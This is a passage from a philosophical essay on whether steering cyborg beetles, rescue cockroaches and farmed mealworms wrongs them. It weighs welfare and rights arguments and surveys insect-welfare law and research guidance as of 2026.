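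Most of this evidence comes from mammals and birds, and some of it applies poorly to insects. A scoliid wasp paralyses the grub of a flower beetle or a related species and lays an egg on it, and the young wasp eats the grub alive. If the grub can feel, that is a much worse death than a bite to the neck. But some species may have kinder habits than people usually expect of insects. Barrett, in the interview by Rodriguez and colleagues, mentions male water bugs that carry their eggs on their backs to protect them, and wood roaches that raise their young in pairs.

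Browning and Veit say that without measurements the debate amounts to trading intuitions, which can support either side. That seems right, so a defender of cyborg beetles can't simply assert that a beetle is better off in a box than in the wild.

### Two survivors from two hundred eggs

Suppose a female beetle lays 200 eggs, all of which hatch, and the population is stable. On average, two of her offspring survive to breed. A defender of keeping beetles in laboratories might say that a wild beetle has a 99% chance of an early death, so almost any life in a laboratory would be an improvement.

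A newly hatched grub will probably die before adulthood. But engineers put backpacks on adults, which have already survived the stages at which most of their siblings died. Wasps that eat grubs, for example, no longer threaten them. Similarly, in a town where half of all children die before the age of five, a woman of thirty no longer faces that risk.

Ng illustrates this with made-up numbers, giving an animal that survives to breed a lifetime welfare of +2 and one that doesn't a welfare of −1. For our 200 eggs, the total is 2 × 2 − 198 = −194, or an average of about −0.97. If life in the laboratory is worth +1, it is nearly two units better than the average grub's life in the wild and one unit worse than the life of a beetle that would have bred there.

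Horta warns that thinking about adults gives us a false picture of nature, because most animals never become adults. He is right about nature as a whole, but the animal in question here is an adult, so the average for all animals would mislead us about its life.

The defender can reasonably reply that not every adult breeds. Some starve, birds eat others, and in many species a few males get most of the matings. If half of all adults breed, Ng's numbers give a new adult an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5, less than the +1 we gave the laboratory. Life in the wild would have the higher expected value only if more than two-thirds of adults bred. But Ng's −1 is for animals that mostly die young. An adult that flies and feeds for several weeks before a bird catches it may have had a reasonably good life, even if it never mates.

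An adult beetle may also live longer in captivity, because a box is probably safer than a wood. As an illustration, if wild adults had a 2% chance of dying each day, only about one in six would still be alive after 90 days.

Whether the extra time is worth having depends on how the beetle spends it. Ng counts mating as a major source of enjoyment for most species, and Browning and Veit would add exploring. A flower beetle kept alone in a box has plenty of jelly but no mate and very little to explore. The darkling beetles that Le and colleagues kept in groups of about twenty did have company. A laboratory can therefore protect a surviving adult from hardships while taking away much of what would make its life good, and nobody has measured which matters more to a beetle.

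### Beetles that would not have existed

None of this applies directly to a beetle bred in a laboratory, which had no life in the wild to lose. People who defend breeding it can use an older argument. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen wrote that "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," meaning that the animal owes its existence to the people who use it.

Henry Salt, an English campaigner for vegetarianism, replied on the pig's behalf in *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896). Salt's pig points out that nobody consulted it before it was born and that it never agreed to be killed in exchange for being given life. It also suspects that the philosopher first decided to eat it and then looked for a moral reason. In *The Humanities of Diet* (1914), Salt called the argument "the logic of the larder" and mocked the idea that an animal could choose before birth to live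 and be eaten.

Salt returned to this argument in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), with an example closer to the beetle. During a parliamentary debate on pigeon-shooting in 1883, Sir Herbert Maxwell argued that a blue rock, a kind of pigeon, would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster answered that the House had to consider a blue rock that already existed, not one that did not yet exist. Salt thought this settled the matter. If an animal owes something in return for the benefit of being born, he wrote, people could justify almost any treatment of it on those grounds. In *The Sanctity of Life* he noted that fox-hunters made the same argument about foxes, which they claimed to have saved from extinction by preserving them for the hunt.

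The weaker of Salt's two objections is that we can't compare existing with not existing, because there is nothing to say about an animal that doesn't exist. This is doubtful. Most of us think that if an animal's whole life would be agony, that is a reason not to breed it, and it seems arbitrary to deny that a very good life could count in favour of breeding it. But Forster's point holds even if existence is a benefit. Once the beetle exists, its keeper has to decide how to treat it, and not existing is no longer an option.

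Another problem with the argument is that it seems to justify creating human beings in order to sell them into slavery, since they too would not otherwise exist (Prindle Institute, 2022). A defender can answer that humans have very different minds from pigs or beetles. That may well be true, but this reply depends on moral status, not on whether the animal would otherwise exist, so it would apply equally to a beetle caught in the wild.

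Matheny and Chan (2005), in *Human diets and animal welfare*, use its own terms to argue against the logic of the larder, which holds that farming benefits animals by bringing them into existence. They point out that many farm animals probably have lives not worth living, and that the resources used for animal products could bring far more animals into existence if used another way. Similarly, someone who wanted to create happy beetles would spend money on carrots to feed them rather than on electronics to control them.

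### The child conceived to be a slave

Philosophers have a more careful version of the larder argument. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited until she was older, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. So if this child's life is worth living, she didn't make it worse off by not waiting. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. An act can seem wrong because of how someone's life goes, even though that person would not have existed without it.

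A laboratory that breeds beetles for steering is in a similar position. Without the project, nobody would have paired a given beetle's parents at that time, and the beetle would not exist. If its life is worth living, the project as a whole has not made it worse off.

Gregory Kavka described a human case in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982). A couple in a society with legal slavery don't plan to have children. A slaveholder offers them $50,000 to produce a child who will be his slave, and they accept because they want to buy a yacht. If the child's life is worth living despite slavery, the couple have not made the child worse off, since it would otherwise never have existed. Yet almost everybody thinks they did something terrible.

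Kavka's explanation was that people must not treat rational beings, or the creation of rational beings, merely as a means. That principle doesn't cover beetles, which aren't rational in his sense, so a critic of cyborg beetles needs a different account of what went wrong.

James Woodward argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) that people can violate someone's rights even if that person gains overall. In one of his examples, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because he is black, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The airline has unintentionally saved his life, but it has still wronged him. In another, the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl comes to believe that his years in Nazi concentration camps deepened his understanding of life. Even if he was right, his imprisonment was no less wrong. Woodward thinks that people have particular interests, such as fair treatment,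 and that a gain elsewhere doesn't cancel an injury to one of them. The slave child has a right to freedom, and its parents created it knowing that somebody would violate that right.

Woodward's argument answers anyone who thinks an overall gain always rules out a wrong, but it is less clear how far it applies to beetles. Refusing the airline's passenger would have been unfair even if the passenger had lived another fifty years. A beetle steered away from a carrot and fed one an hour later has arguably got what it wanted, only later. If all a beetle's claims come down to its welfare, a gain in one place may really make up for a loss in another. Woodward shows that some beings can be wronged despite an overall gain, but he can't show that beetles are among them.

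Critics of the beetle project have an easier reply, because breeding a beetle and steering it are separate acts. The decision to breed determines which beetle exists, and it will be the same beetle whether or not an engineer later steers it. The non-identity problem may therefore offer a defence of breeding the beetle, but not of steering it. Kavka's couple could likewise have returned the money and raised the child in freedom.

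### Benefits that nobody asked for

Seana Shiffrin, in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), asks when we may harm someone for their own good without their consent. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if there is no other way to save his life, because this prevents a greater harm. Now suppose a rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of an island he can reach only by air. He drops gold bars from a plane, trying not to hit anyone, but one breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps a fortune and may even be glad it happened. Shiffrin thinks the rich man has still wronged him, because he imposed a serious harm just to give him something extra.

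A defender could compare the beetle's case to the rescuer's, because food and a box protect the beetle from harm by hunger and birds. This argument has some force for a beetle caught in the wild, but a beetle bred in a colony was never in danger from birds. Even for the wild beetle, the cases differ, because the rescuer had to break the man's arm to save him, whereas the electrodes don't keep birds away.

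However, Shiffrin's argument applies only partly to beetles. She thinks harm is especially serious because it puts a gap between a person's will and the life they have to lead, and her objection to unrequested benefits depends partly on people having the authority to decide whether to accept them. A beetle can want to go left, but it can't weigh a broken arm against a gold bar, so deciding for it doesn't disrespect its judgement. Her distinction is a good guide to when a benefit excuses a harm, but it doesn't show that a beetle has the same authority over its life as the islander.

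The defender can still argue that the arrangement is a fair exchange. Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) is about exchanges that benefit both sides but may still be unfair. If a driver is stuck in a snowdrift and the owner of the only tow truck for miles charges ten times the usual price, she may do well to pay it, but the owner has still taken advantage of her. On Wertheimer's account, she should compare the price with what she would have paid in an ordinary competitive market, so being better off than in the snowdrift doesn't make the price fair.

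He also found it puzzling that helping the driver at a high price could be worse than ignoring her, since the truck's owner was free to drive past and she prefers paying to being left in the snow. The defender can make the same argument about a wild beetle. The engineer had no duty to feed it, and if being caught, fed and steered is better for it than being left in the wood, it's hard to see how the engineer treated it worse than the hikers who walked past did.

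Part of the answer is that the stranded driver agrees to pay. Without agreement, being free to leave someone alone doesn't make it acceptable to impose a loss on them along with a benefit. A passer-by needn't give a busker anything. If he drops £100 into the hat and walks off with a guitar worth £50, the busker is £50 better off, but the passer-by has still stolen the guitar. However, the busker owns his guitar, and the two sides dispute whether a beetle has any similar right over its own movements. Wertheimer's puzzle therefore remains a difficulty for critics who think that a beetle's claims are only about its welfare.

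It is also hard to say how much jelly would fairly compensate a beetle for an hour of being steered, since there is no market to set a rate. One could instead compare what each side gains. The beetle gets food that costs almost nothing, while the laboratory gets its results or, in a disaster, finds a survivor. This looks lopsided, although the beetle can't use much more than it gets, because extra jelly is no use to it once it is full.

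### Food without control

A benefit can excuse a burden that is needed to produce it. A nurse may stick a needle into a baby because there is no good way to vaccinate it without one, but the vaccine's benefit doesn't justify pulling the baby's hair as well. Steering a beetle seems more like pulling hair, since the beetle can eat carrots without anyone controlling its legs.

This comparison already exists in the laboratory, where an unsteered beetle in the same colony gets the same food and care as the steered ones but never has a wire in its antenna. Compared with this third baseline, steering brings a beetle no benefit, though it may do very little harm if the surgery is painless and the trials are short.

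A defender may object that nobody would pay for the carrots if they couldn't steer the beetles. This is often true, since research money buys the food and would stop if the research did. But the people in charge have made the food depend on the steering. A father who fed his daughter only because she earned money in a factory could make the same argument, and we would reply that he ought to feed her anyway.

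That reply applies to the beetle too, at least if it has claims. A keeper who puts a beetle in a box stops it from finding its own food. Anyone who does that to an animal that can suffer takes on a duty to feed it, just as someone who buys a dog does. So the keeper already owes the beetle its jelly and can't treat the jelly as compensation for something else, any more than a prison can make inmates take part in experiments in return for dinner.

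Protection is slightly different, because people who take a beetle out of the wild remove dangers they didn't create. But the box protects the beetle, not the steering. The beetle may be less safe while an operator steers it through a collapsed building than at any other time in its adult life.

### When there may be no complaint

The case against the provision argument is strong so far, but it has assumed that people could do something better for the beetle. Sometimes they may not be able to. Suppose an early frost will kill a wild beetle within days, and a laboratory can take it in only by using it in a steering project, because no other money is available. Researchers implant electrodes in the beetle under anaesthetic. It then spends two months in a warm, roomy enclosure with other beetles, and a total of one hour under the researchers' control.

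Suppose the beetle's remaining life is worth 1 outdoors, 6 in the enclosure with steering and 7 in the enclosure without it. The defender is right that the beetle gains 5 over life outdoors. If the laboratory could have kept the beetle without steering it, the critic is also right that steering makes its life worse by 1. But if that was never an option, nobody could have done better for this beetle than the laboratory did.

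If only welfare matters, it is hard to see what complaint the beetle has left. A utilitarian would approve of taking it in even if the steering served no useful purpose. If claims rest on interests, a defender can add that a claim is supposed to protect its holder, and that honouring a claim against steering would here mean leaving the beetle to freeze. A person in that position might still refuse, and we would have to respect the refusal, but a beetle can't take a view of the bargain as a whole, so there may be no refusal to respect. This argument uses the narrower version of the premise that a benefit rules out a wrong, which the example of the neighbour who lets himself into a woman's house doesn't refute.

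A rights-based critic can still object that if a beetle has a right not to be used, saving it from the frost doesn't give anyone permission to use it afterwards, just as the captain had no right to a month of deck-scrubbing. But the critic would have to defend that right for an animal with a very simple mind, in a case where respecting it does the animal no good. The appeal to a safer, better-fed life seems to me the most reasonable defense of controlling beetles.

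 It depends on two conditions, though: the beetle must really gain overall, and nobody can have a better option for it.

Both conditions are hard to meet in practice. For a wild adult, nobody has measured the life it would otherwise have had, so the gain is mostly a guess unless some obvious danger, such as the frost, is about to kill it. For a beetle from a laboratory colony, a better option is usually available, because its keepers can put it back with the others and go on feeding it.

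## Three cases judged step by step

The same six questions can have different answers for a beetle that engineers retire, a cockroach that might save a life and a mealworm that a farmer kills for food.

### A flower beetle in a flight laboratory

Suppose a laboratory buys a young adult flower beetle from a breeder. An engineer anaesthetises it, runs fine wires into its flight muscles and mounts a 1.2-gram backpack like the one in the 2022 flight experiment. The backpack weighs 12% to 15% as much as the beetle, like a load of 8 to 10 kilograms on a 70-kilogram person. The beetle flies for less than an hour in total over two weeks, and the engineer learns what one of its muscles does. The engineer then takes out the wires and keeps the beetle in a warm box with sugar jelly until it dies of old age.

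Nobody knows whether this beetle feels anything, and people often mistakenly treat that as a "no". It is also a mistake to treat what bees did in an experiment as if the beetle had done it. Meeting two of the eight criteria is weak evidence of feeling, but it is enough to justify a few minutes of anaesthetic.

If the beetle does feel, it has a claim against avoidable pain under most theories that give animals any claims. Sympathy is a poor guide to whether an insect has such a claim. A glossy flower beetle probably gets more sympathy than a cockroach, although the evidence that cockroaches feel is much better.

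The beetle's stake in freedom is harder to judge. The electrodes may steer it away from where it was going, but in a bare arena it may not have been going anywhere in particular. Calling it a slave or a robot assumes an answer without examining the beetle.

The beetle's short life doesn't excuse steering it, but it would matter if the experiment shortened that life further. If the wires or the load killed the beetle after two months when it would have lived for five, it would have lost more than half its adult life. A laboratory that promises a normal lifespan should publish survival figures.

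The jelly and the box don't excuse the steering either, since the engineer could have provided both without fitting the backpack. The usual mistake is to compare the beetle with one that a bird has just caught.

On a welfare-based view, the experiment is probably acceptable, because the beetle loses little if the anaesthetic works and people learn something about flight. A demonstration from which nobody learned anything would be harder to defend. On a rights-based view, the verdict depends on how strong the beetle's claims are. If they are weak, useful knowledge may be a good enough reason to override them, provided the engineer takes care of the beetle. If the beetle has a strong right not to be harmed, the surgery probably violates that right, even if the steering does not harm the beetle.

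A sceptic who thinks beetles feel nothing will say nobody has wronged this one. Even so, sceptics often take precautions. Adamo says in Undark's *If Insects Feel Pain, Should They Be Protected in Research?* that she chills her caterpillars before invasive experiments, partly to teach junior researchers to respect the animals in their care. Matthew Cobb, a neuroscientist who also doubts that insects are conscious, chills his flies in a fridge when he has to kill them, because drowning them in alcohol "looks kind of sad".

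Retiring a beetle usually can't mean releasing it. The Insect Welfare Research Society's *Guidelines for Protecting and Promoting Insect Welfare in Research* (2024) recommend release only when it is lawful and good for both the insect and the local population. A tropical beetle released in a foreign city could starve or spread disease. Its keepers can do more for it by giving it somewhere to hide and, if its species benefits from company, other beetles to live with.

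### The Queensland rescue cockroaches

In August 2026, engineers at the University of Queensland and the University of New South Wales published work on "Paraborgs", cockroaches that carry a needle to people trapped under rubble. The animals are giant burrowing cockroaches, not beetles. They weigh about 34 to 40 grams and can live up to ten years.

In *Paraborg*, Le, Phan and colleagues (2026) put electrodes into each cockroach's antennae and its cerci, a pair of sense organs at the rear, so that an operator could turn the insect and speed it up. Some cockroaches carried a camera and others a spring-loaded syringe. To fire the syringe, the operator heated a wire, which cut a fishing line and released the spring. Citric acid then mixed with potassium bicarbonate and produced carbon dioxide, which pushed the drug out through the needle.

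In the main test, the operator had to guide a cockroach past three checkpoints and inject a slab of silicone. Five cockroaches made five attempts each. All 25 attempts got past the last checkpoint, and 18 (72%) ended in a successful injection. In five of the failures, the operator fired from about 15 to 25 centimetres away and the needle bounced off. In the other two, the cockroach turned at the wrong moment. The team also reports a success rate of up to 95%, but that covers only shots from within 15 centimetres. The 72% figure better reflects the whole task, though even that figure comes from a test on a flat fabric floor, without rubble or a patient.

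Each run took about five minutes. The cockroaches had at least an hour to recover from the implantation and at least half an hour after each run. Afterwards the engineers removed the electrodes and returned the animals to their colonies. According to the University of Queensland's *Paramedic cockroaches*, the team anaesthetises the cockroaches while fitting the electronics, and the insects live as long as other cockroaches once the harnesses are off.

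Those two assurances come from a press release. The paper's main text names no anaesthetic and gives no survival figures. Confirming a normal lifespan could also take a decade in a species that lives this long. The assurances may well be true, but a judge should give them less weight than published data.

The paper reports that while the team was choosing its signals, cockroaches turned violently and tried to remove the electrodes when the pulses to their antennae were too long. When each burst of stimulation lasted 1.5 seconds, they often resisted the turn or stopped moving, which Le and colleagues thought might be a sign of tissue damage. The team chose milder settings for the main trials, but if a cockroach stopped responding to stimulation of both its antennae and its cerci, the operator raised the frequency.

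An animal can pull at a wire without feeling anything. But adult cockroaches and their relatives meet six of the eight criteria, so it would be reckless to ignore this behaviour. The stakes are probably higher for each cockroach than for each flower beetle, because there is better evidence that cockroaches feel and because some of the signals seem to have bothered them.

The lifespan argument does not apply here, since a giant burrowing cockroach may live almost as long as a dog. The provision argument is slightly stronger because the cockroaches got gum leaves, weekly apple and clean housing, but they could have had all of this without electrodes.

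A real rescue would also weaken the idea that people protect a cockroach because it is a valuable tool. Le and colleagues suggest sending larger swarms, so that losing one cockroach would be less likely to end the mission. Larger swarms make sense for the person under the rubble, but they give the operator less reason to protect any one cockroach.

The same laboratory also hopes to use beetles. In the University of Queensland's *Cyborg beetles could revolutionise urban search and rescue* (2025), the engineer Thang Vo-Doan describes a tool that would pinpoint a trapped person and give clues to their injuries. The reasoning about rescue applies to those beetles too, but the evidence about feeling does not.

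### Wronging an animal for a good reason

Even if the cockroach has a claim not to be steered, people might still be right to steer it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Almost everyone thinks the hiker may do this but should pay for the furniture. If he had burned old chairs from a rubbish dump, he would owe nobody anything.

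Some philosophers wouldn't say that the hiker wronged the owner, because they reserve that word for unjustified breaches. The choice of word matters less than whether the hiker owes the owner something afterwards. If a cockroach has no claim, an operator can steer it under a building to save a child or to amuse some guests, without having to justify either. If it has a claim, the operator needs a good enough reason each time, must use the least harmful method that works, and owes the animal something afterwards, such as food, rest and an end to its use.

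Saving a trapped person is about as good a reason as there is. It can justify frightening a cockroach, and probably also risking its life, if there is a real chance that the cockroach will help and nothing less harmful would work as well. It can't justify harm that the rescue doesn't need, such as skipping the anaesthetic to save ten minutes during preparations the week before.

Nobody was trapped in the Queensland arena, so the case for those trials depends on the chance that they will lead to rescues later. Suppose a programme uses 1,000 cockroaches and has a one in ten chance of producing a system that saves 20 people. On average, it would save one life for every 500 cockroaches, which seems worthwhile if each animal gets an anaesthetic and an hour or so of steering. If the chance is one in 10,000, it would save one life for every 500,000 cockroaches, and the programme looks much harder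 to justify.

Nobody knows the real chance. Vo-Doan hopes to see cyborg insect teams in real emergencies within five to ten years. But Le and colleagues acknowledge that concrete can weaken the Bluetooth signal, that the half-millilitre syringe limits the dose, and that the needle strikes with more force than people usually use to push one into human skin. They also argue that small robots still lack the endurance and adaptability for this work. If so, the cockroaches may be necessary for now, but that could change before the cockroaches are ready.

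On a welfare-based view, a rescue with a reasonable chance of success is clearly justified, and so are the trials if the programme is serious. If insects have weak claims, the conclusions are much the same, except that we also owe the insects something.

A view that gives insects strong rights may not allow people to send a cockroach into rubble to save a child. Tom Regan thought that if a lifeboat were too full, the people in it should throw a dog overboard before a person, because death would be a smaller loss to the dog. But he denied that this would justify experimenting on the dog, since a dog in a laboratory is in danger only because people put it there. The same is true of the cockroach. Many people will find this view too strict when a child's life is at stake, and that is one of the best reasons to doubt that insects have such strong rights.

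A sceptic will think the cockroach isn't wronged, and should worry instead about the patient, who may be unconscious and can't object to an insect carrying a loaded syringe.

### A mealworm on a farm

Farmers raise mealworms for food and animal feed. The larvae live in trays with plenty to eat and no predators, and farmers usually kill them before they turn into beetles. Freedom may matter less in this case, because nobody puts electrodes in the larvae and, as Sánchez-Velázquez and Hernández-Álvarez note, they tolerate crowding better than adults do. The claims most at stake are not to be hurt, especially when they are killed, and perhaps not to be killed at all.

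There is little evidence that mealworms feel, apart from the experiment with apple and lemon juice. But they have the kind of genes that fruit flies use to detect harmful heat, and several ways of killing mealworms use heat.

Some farms kill mealworms by freezing them, a method British farmers often choose because it resembles a cold night. Some veterinary guidelines don't accept freezing as humane, because an insect may keep reacting to harm as it cools. The Insect Welfare Research Society accepts it for research but prefers liquid nitrogen, which works faster. Other farms use near-boiling water or carbon dioxide. Slowly drying the insects alive seems the hardest method to defend, because it exposes them to heat for longer and doesn't quickly make them unconscious.

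Grinding sounds the most brutal but may be among the kindest methods, so people who judge by how gruesome a method looks could easily pick the wrong one. In one study that Sánchez-Velázquez and Hernández-Álvarez describe, mealworms had a 96% chance of dying instantly when the grinder's plate had 2.55-millimetre holes and filler was added at the end of the run. With larger holes and no filler, the chance fell to about 73%. Out of a million mealworms, which weigh roughly 100 kilograms, about 35,000 would not die instantly with the better settings, compared with about 270,000 with the worse ones.

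A mealworm's short life is a weak defence of farming it, because the farmer decides when it dies. A landlord who plans to evict a tenant in a month can't excuse a broken boiler by saying that the tenant will only be cold for a month. Unlike a steered beetle that lives out its life, the farmed mealworm loses its whole adulthood. The farmer's plan to kill it early doesn't make that loss smaller, though the loss may be small anyway if the larva has little connection to the beetle it would have become.

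The provision argument is strongest for farmed mealworms. Most grubs in the wild die young, so the average wild hatchling is the right comparison for a larva, though it wasn't for an adult flower beetle. A mealworm on a well-run farm may well have a better life than that average. But the farmer still chooses how to kill it, and feeding it wheat bran for months doesn't justify a slow death when a quick one is available.

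Saving a life is a much stronger reason than feeding people who have plenty of other food. IPIFF's *Ensuring High Standards of Animal Welfare in Insect Production* (2022), a factsheet from the European insect industry, argues that insects can help to feed a growing population sustainably. That could be a good reason to farm them if people would otherwise go hungry. If people would eat chicken instead, the number of animals matters too. About 20,000 mealworms, each weighing a tenth of a gram, weigh as much as one two-kilogram chicken.

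On a welfare-based view, the verdict depends on how many insects are involved and how they are killed. If mealworms feel and their lives are mildly pleasant, a farm that kills them instantly might do some good. If a quarter of them die slowly, the suffering could far exceed anything in a cyborg laboratory. This result is awkward for anyone who is appalled by cyborg beetles but willing to feed mealworms to hens.

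On a rights-based view, even Lockwood's undemanding rule forbids killing insects when people could avoid it with little or no loss to themselves, so it may well rule out eating mealworms as a snack. Someone with few other sources of protein would have a better excuse. A stronger right not to be harmed would rule out most of the industry. A sceptic has no objection on the mealworms' behalf, but should still accept a better grinder plate if it costs little, for the same reason that Adamo chills her caterpillars.

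### What the safeguards can do

Each safeguard addresses a particular complaint, but people often offer it in response to a different one. An anaesthetic, for example, addresses objections to the surgery but not to the steering.

| Safeguard | What it answers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | Pain during surgery | Pain afterwards, and being steered |
| Time limits | Long periods of frustration or fear | The rest of the animal's time in captivity |
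| Rest between runs | Tiredness and overstimulation | Whether the signals are unpleasant |
| Retirement | Losing the rest of its life, and part of what people owe it for its work | Whatever has already happened to it |
| Fewer animals | The total amount of harm | The complaint of each animal that people still use |
| Robots instead | Every complaint the animal could have | Whether the robot can do the job as well |

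An insect that stops moving under anaesthetic may only be immobilised, so the Insect Welfare Research Society advises waiting a little longer before starting the procedure. It suggests using cold, carbon dioxide or isoflurane, a gas that vets also use, but acknowledges that nobody is sure which is best.

Some engineers are trying to make the steering gentler. *Ergonomic Insect Headgear and Abdominal Buckle with Surface Stimulators* describes 3D-printed parts that snap onto an insect and stimulate it from the outside, without implanted wires. The University of Osaka's *AI listens to insect body signals to guide cyborg cockroaches* (2026) reports a proposal to guide insects using signals from inside their bodies as well as their visible behaviour. If those signals showed that an insect was under strain, an operator could stop before it began pulling at its electrodes. They could also help an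 operator get more work out of the insect, so the benefit to the insect depends on who decides when to stop.

For mealworms the most useful safeguard is a quick death. Retirement would defeat the purpose of the farm.

### Law and guidance in late 2026

In most countries, the main animal welfare laws don't cover any of the three practices. Ireland (2025), in *Six-legged suffering*, reports that hardly any such laws anywhere protect insects, although people may use between 2 billion and 15 billion insects a year in research and education alone.

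Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and their relatives. A minister can add other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve, but as of late 2026 no minister had added insects.

Even if one did, the Act wouldn't make it a crime to hurt a beetle. The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* (FAOLEX, 2022) set up a committee that reports on whether the government has properly considered animal welfare in its policies, and a minister has to respond. The separate laws on cruelty and experiments don't cover insects.

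The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'*, published in January 2026, reviewed the patchwork and found some oddities. Zoo licensing covers insects, and the rules on killing animals mention avoidable pain in invertebrates, but there is no guidance on what that means. A minister could extend the cruelty law to invertebrates, but by the committee's account that law leaves out larval forms, so adding beetles might still not protect a mealworm. The committee recommended a clear process for reviewing new evidence of sentience, and the 126 signatories of the open letter recommended much the same that November.

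Directive 2010/63 governs animal experiments in the European Union. *Honeybee Sentience* (Bava, Formato and colleagues, 2025) points out that octopuses and their relatives are the only invertebrates it covers, and proposes adding honeybees in stages. *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* (Varoni, Dessì and colleagues, 2026) reports that most European countries require no ethical approval for experiments on cockroaches, and presents this as part of the animals' appeal as a substitute for vertebrates. Crump and colleagues advise against replacing vertebrates with insects as a general policy, because this could move the harm to animals whose welfare nobody is checking.

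American federal law protects even less. The Animal Welfare Act covers only warm-blooded animals and exempts the rats and mice bred for research, so insects are far from being included. Norway is unusual in regulating research on honeybees. In Australia, where the rescue cockroaches live, some states protect octopuses or crabs, according to *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Browning, Burn and colleagues, 2025).

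A practice isn't harmless just because it is legal. Octopuses, for example, could feel pain before Parliament passed an Act about them.

Researchers who want to do more than the law requires can follow voluntary guidance. The Insect Welfare Research Society updates its guidelines every year, most recently in 2026. The guidelines follow the usual principles for laboratory animals, which are to replace live animals where possible, use fewer of them and treat them better. The Royal Entomological Society's *Insect Welfare and Best Practices Hub* offers a scoring sheet for signs of distress and advice on planning when to end an experiment. When the society asked British universities whether they included insects in their ethics procedures, 51.6% said they did.

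The Insect Welfare Research Society's 2024 guidelines would help with most of the complaints about surgery, housing and killing. But they contain nothing specific about taking control of an insect's movements, so an engineer who followed them carefully would still have to decide alone how long it is fair to steer a beetle.
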